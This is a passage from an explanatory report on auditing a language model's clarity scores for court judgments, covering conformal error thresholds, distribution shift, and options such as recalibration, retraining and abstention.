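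Hong and colleagues conclude that alignment can't replace informative initial scores. The evidence supports this well for the direct scores, where alignment used only one number per text. But in RULERS, alignment used several trait scores, and the labels could determine how much weight the regression gave each one. Some of RULERS' advantage may come from this extra information rather than from the checklist or the quotations. A fairer comparison would also fit the regression to all the trait scores that one of the competing methods produces.

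For each kind of text, the labels and the test texts came from the same collection. The results therefore suggest what the publisher might gain from labelling 100 or 200 court judgments, but they don't show that an alignment fitted to science news would work on judgments. Hong and colleagues say that a substantially different domain may need a new checklist and new labels.

### Limiting the error rate

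The publisher may care more about keeping unclear judgments out of its casebook than about the average score. Conformal methods can set a threshold for this without assuming a particular distribution of scores. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues, 2026) analyses such thresholds for detectors of AI-written text, where the error to avoid is flagging a human author. It contains proofs but no experiments.

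For clarity, the publisher would collect a random sample of $m$ judgments that the teachers called unclear. For each new judgment it computes

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S_i \ge S_{\text{new}}\}}{m+1}$$

where the numerator counts the unclear judgments that score at least as high as the new one, plus one. It accepts the new judgment if $p$ is at most the permitted error rate $\alpha$. With 99 unclear judgments and an $\alpha$ of 5 percent, a new judgment gets in only if at most four of the 99 score as high. If the new judgment is itself unclear and comes from the same population, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at most a 5 percent chance of getting in.

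The sample must contain at least 19 unclear judgments for an error rate of 5 percent, 99 for 1 percent and 999 for 0.1 percent. With fewer, even a score above all those in the sample would be rejected. A sample that meets these minimums may still let few clear judgments pass. The error rate is guaranteed only on average over possible samples, so an unlucky sample can set the threshold too low.

The 5 percent is the share of unclear judgments that get into the casebook, but they could make up much more than 5 percent of the casebook itself. For example, if 900 of 1,000 judgments are unclear, 45 of them get in. If 30 of the 100 clear judgments also get in, 45 of the casebook's 75 judgments, or 60 percent, are unclear.

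Using a threshold fitted to old documents weakens the guarantee. Mandap and colleagues show that, if the new documents are independent of the calibration sample, the error rate can rise to

$$\alpha + \mathrm{TV}(P_{\text{old}}, P_{\text{new}})$$

The second term is the total variation distance, the largest difference between any set of documents' probability in the old population and its probability in the new one. A distance of 0.10 would raise the limit from 5 to 15 percent. Between unclear science articles and unclear court judgments, the distance is close to 1, so the limit is useless, though the actual error rate might still be low.

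Even when two courts are similar, it is hard to prove that the distance between them is small. If one classifier fails to separate their judgments, a better one might still succeed. Comparing the texts directly doesn't help much either, because two samples of 100 judgments would probably have no document in common, whether the courts drew on the same enormous range of possible judgments or on completely separate ones. Mandap and colleagues therefore say that a small sample from the new population can't establish an upper limit on the distance without further assumptions.

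Testing the threshold on new documents does not require knowing the distance. If the publisher decides in advance to test 59 random unclear judgments from the new court, and none passes the threshold, it can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of that court's unclear judgments would pass. To have the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent, it would need to test 2,995 unclear judgments and find that none passes.

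### Recalibrate, retrain, restrict or abstain

Recalibration takes the least work when the scores have the right order but the wrong level. Shifting every score by the same amount may not be enough, though. In the banded sample, lowering every score by 0.4 would correct the archive's average but leave the top tenth 0.6 too high. The publisher would do better to fit a curve to some of the labelled judgments and test it on the rest.

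If the scores rank documents in the wrong order, the publisher needs a better model. Retraining can help, but it usually takes more labels than an audit provides. Even 1,000 new ratings improved the translation metric COMET only modestly on biomedical text. The choice of labels matters as much as their number. If the clarity model scores formal writing too highly because it was trained on a language model's ratings with the same bias, retraining it on more of those ratings would probably reproduce the fault.

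Restricting the model to certain documents takes less work, and makes sense if there is a good reason to expect it to work on them. For example, the publisher might use it only on judgments short enough to fit within the encoder's length limit. Picking the group after seeing the results is risky. If the scores were unrelated to clarity in all of ten courts, and the audit covered 20 judgments from each, the highest correlation among the courts would typically be about 0.36 by chance. The publisher should confirm any apparent success with new labels from the same court.

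Abstention leaves individual documents undecided and passes them to an editor. This suits a publisher that can accept missing some good judgments, but a cautious rule can leave most documents undecided, as Schmaltz's detector did with social media posts. A judgment that fails the conformal threshold isn't necessarily unclear. Similarly, Mandap and colleagues don't treat a text as proven human because it raised no alert. If the correlation is so low that the scores add almost nothing to the labels, Arawjo advises discarding the scores and using the human ratings alone, or improving the judge and testing it again on separate data.

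Lonkar points out that an audit sample is no longer fresh once someone has used its results to modify a system, so the modified system needs a new sample. This applies to changes to either the model or its threshold. Since 200 judgments can take 250 hours of reading, the publisher should set some aside before anyone compares the ratings with the scores, and keep them for testing a modified system.
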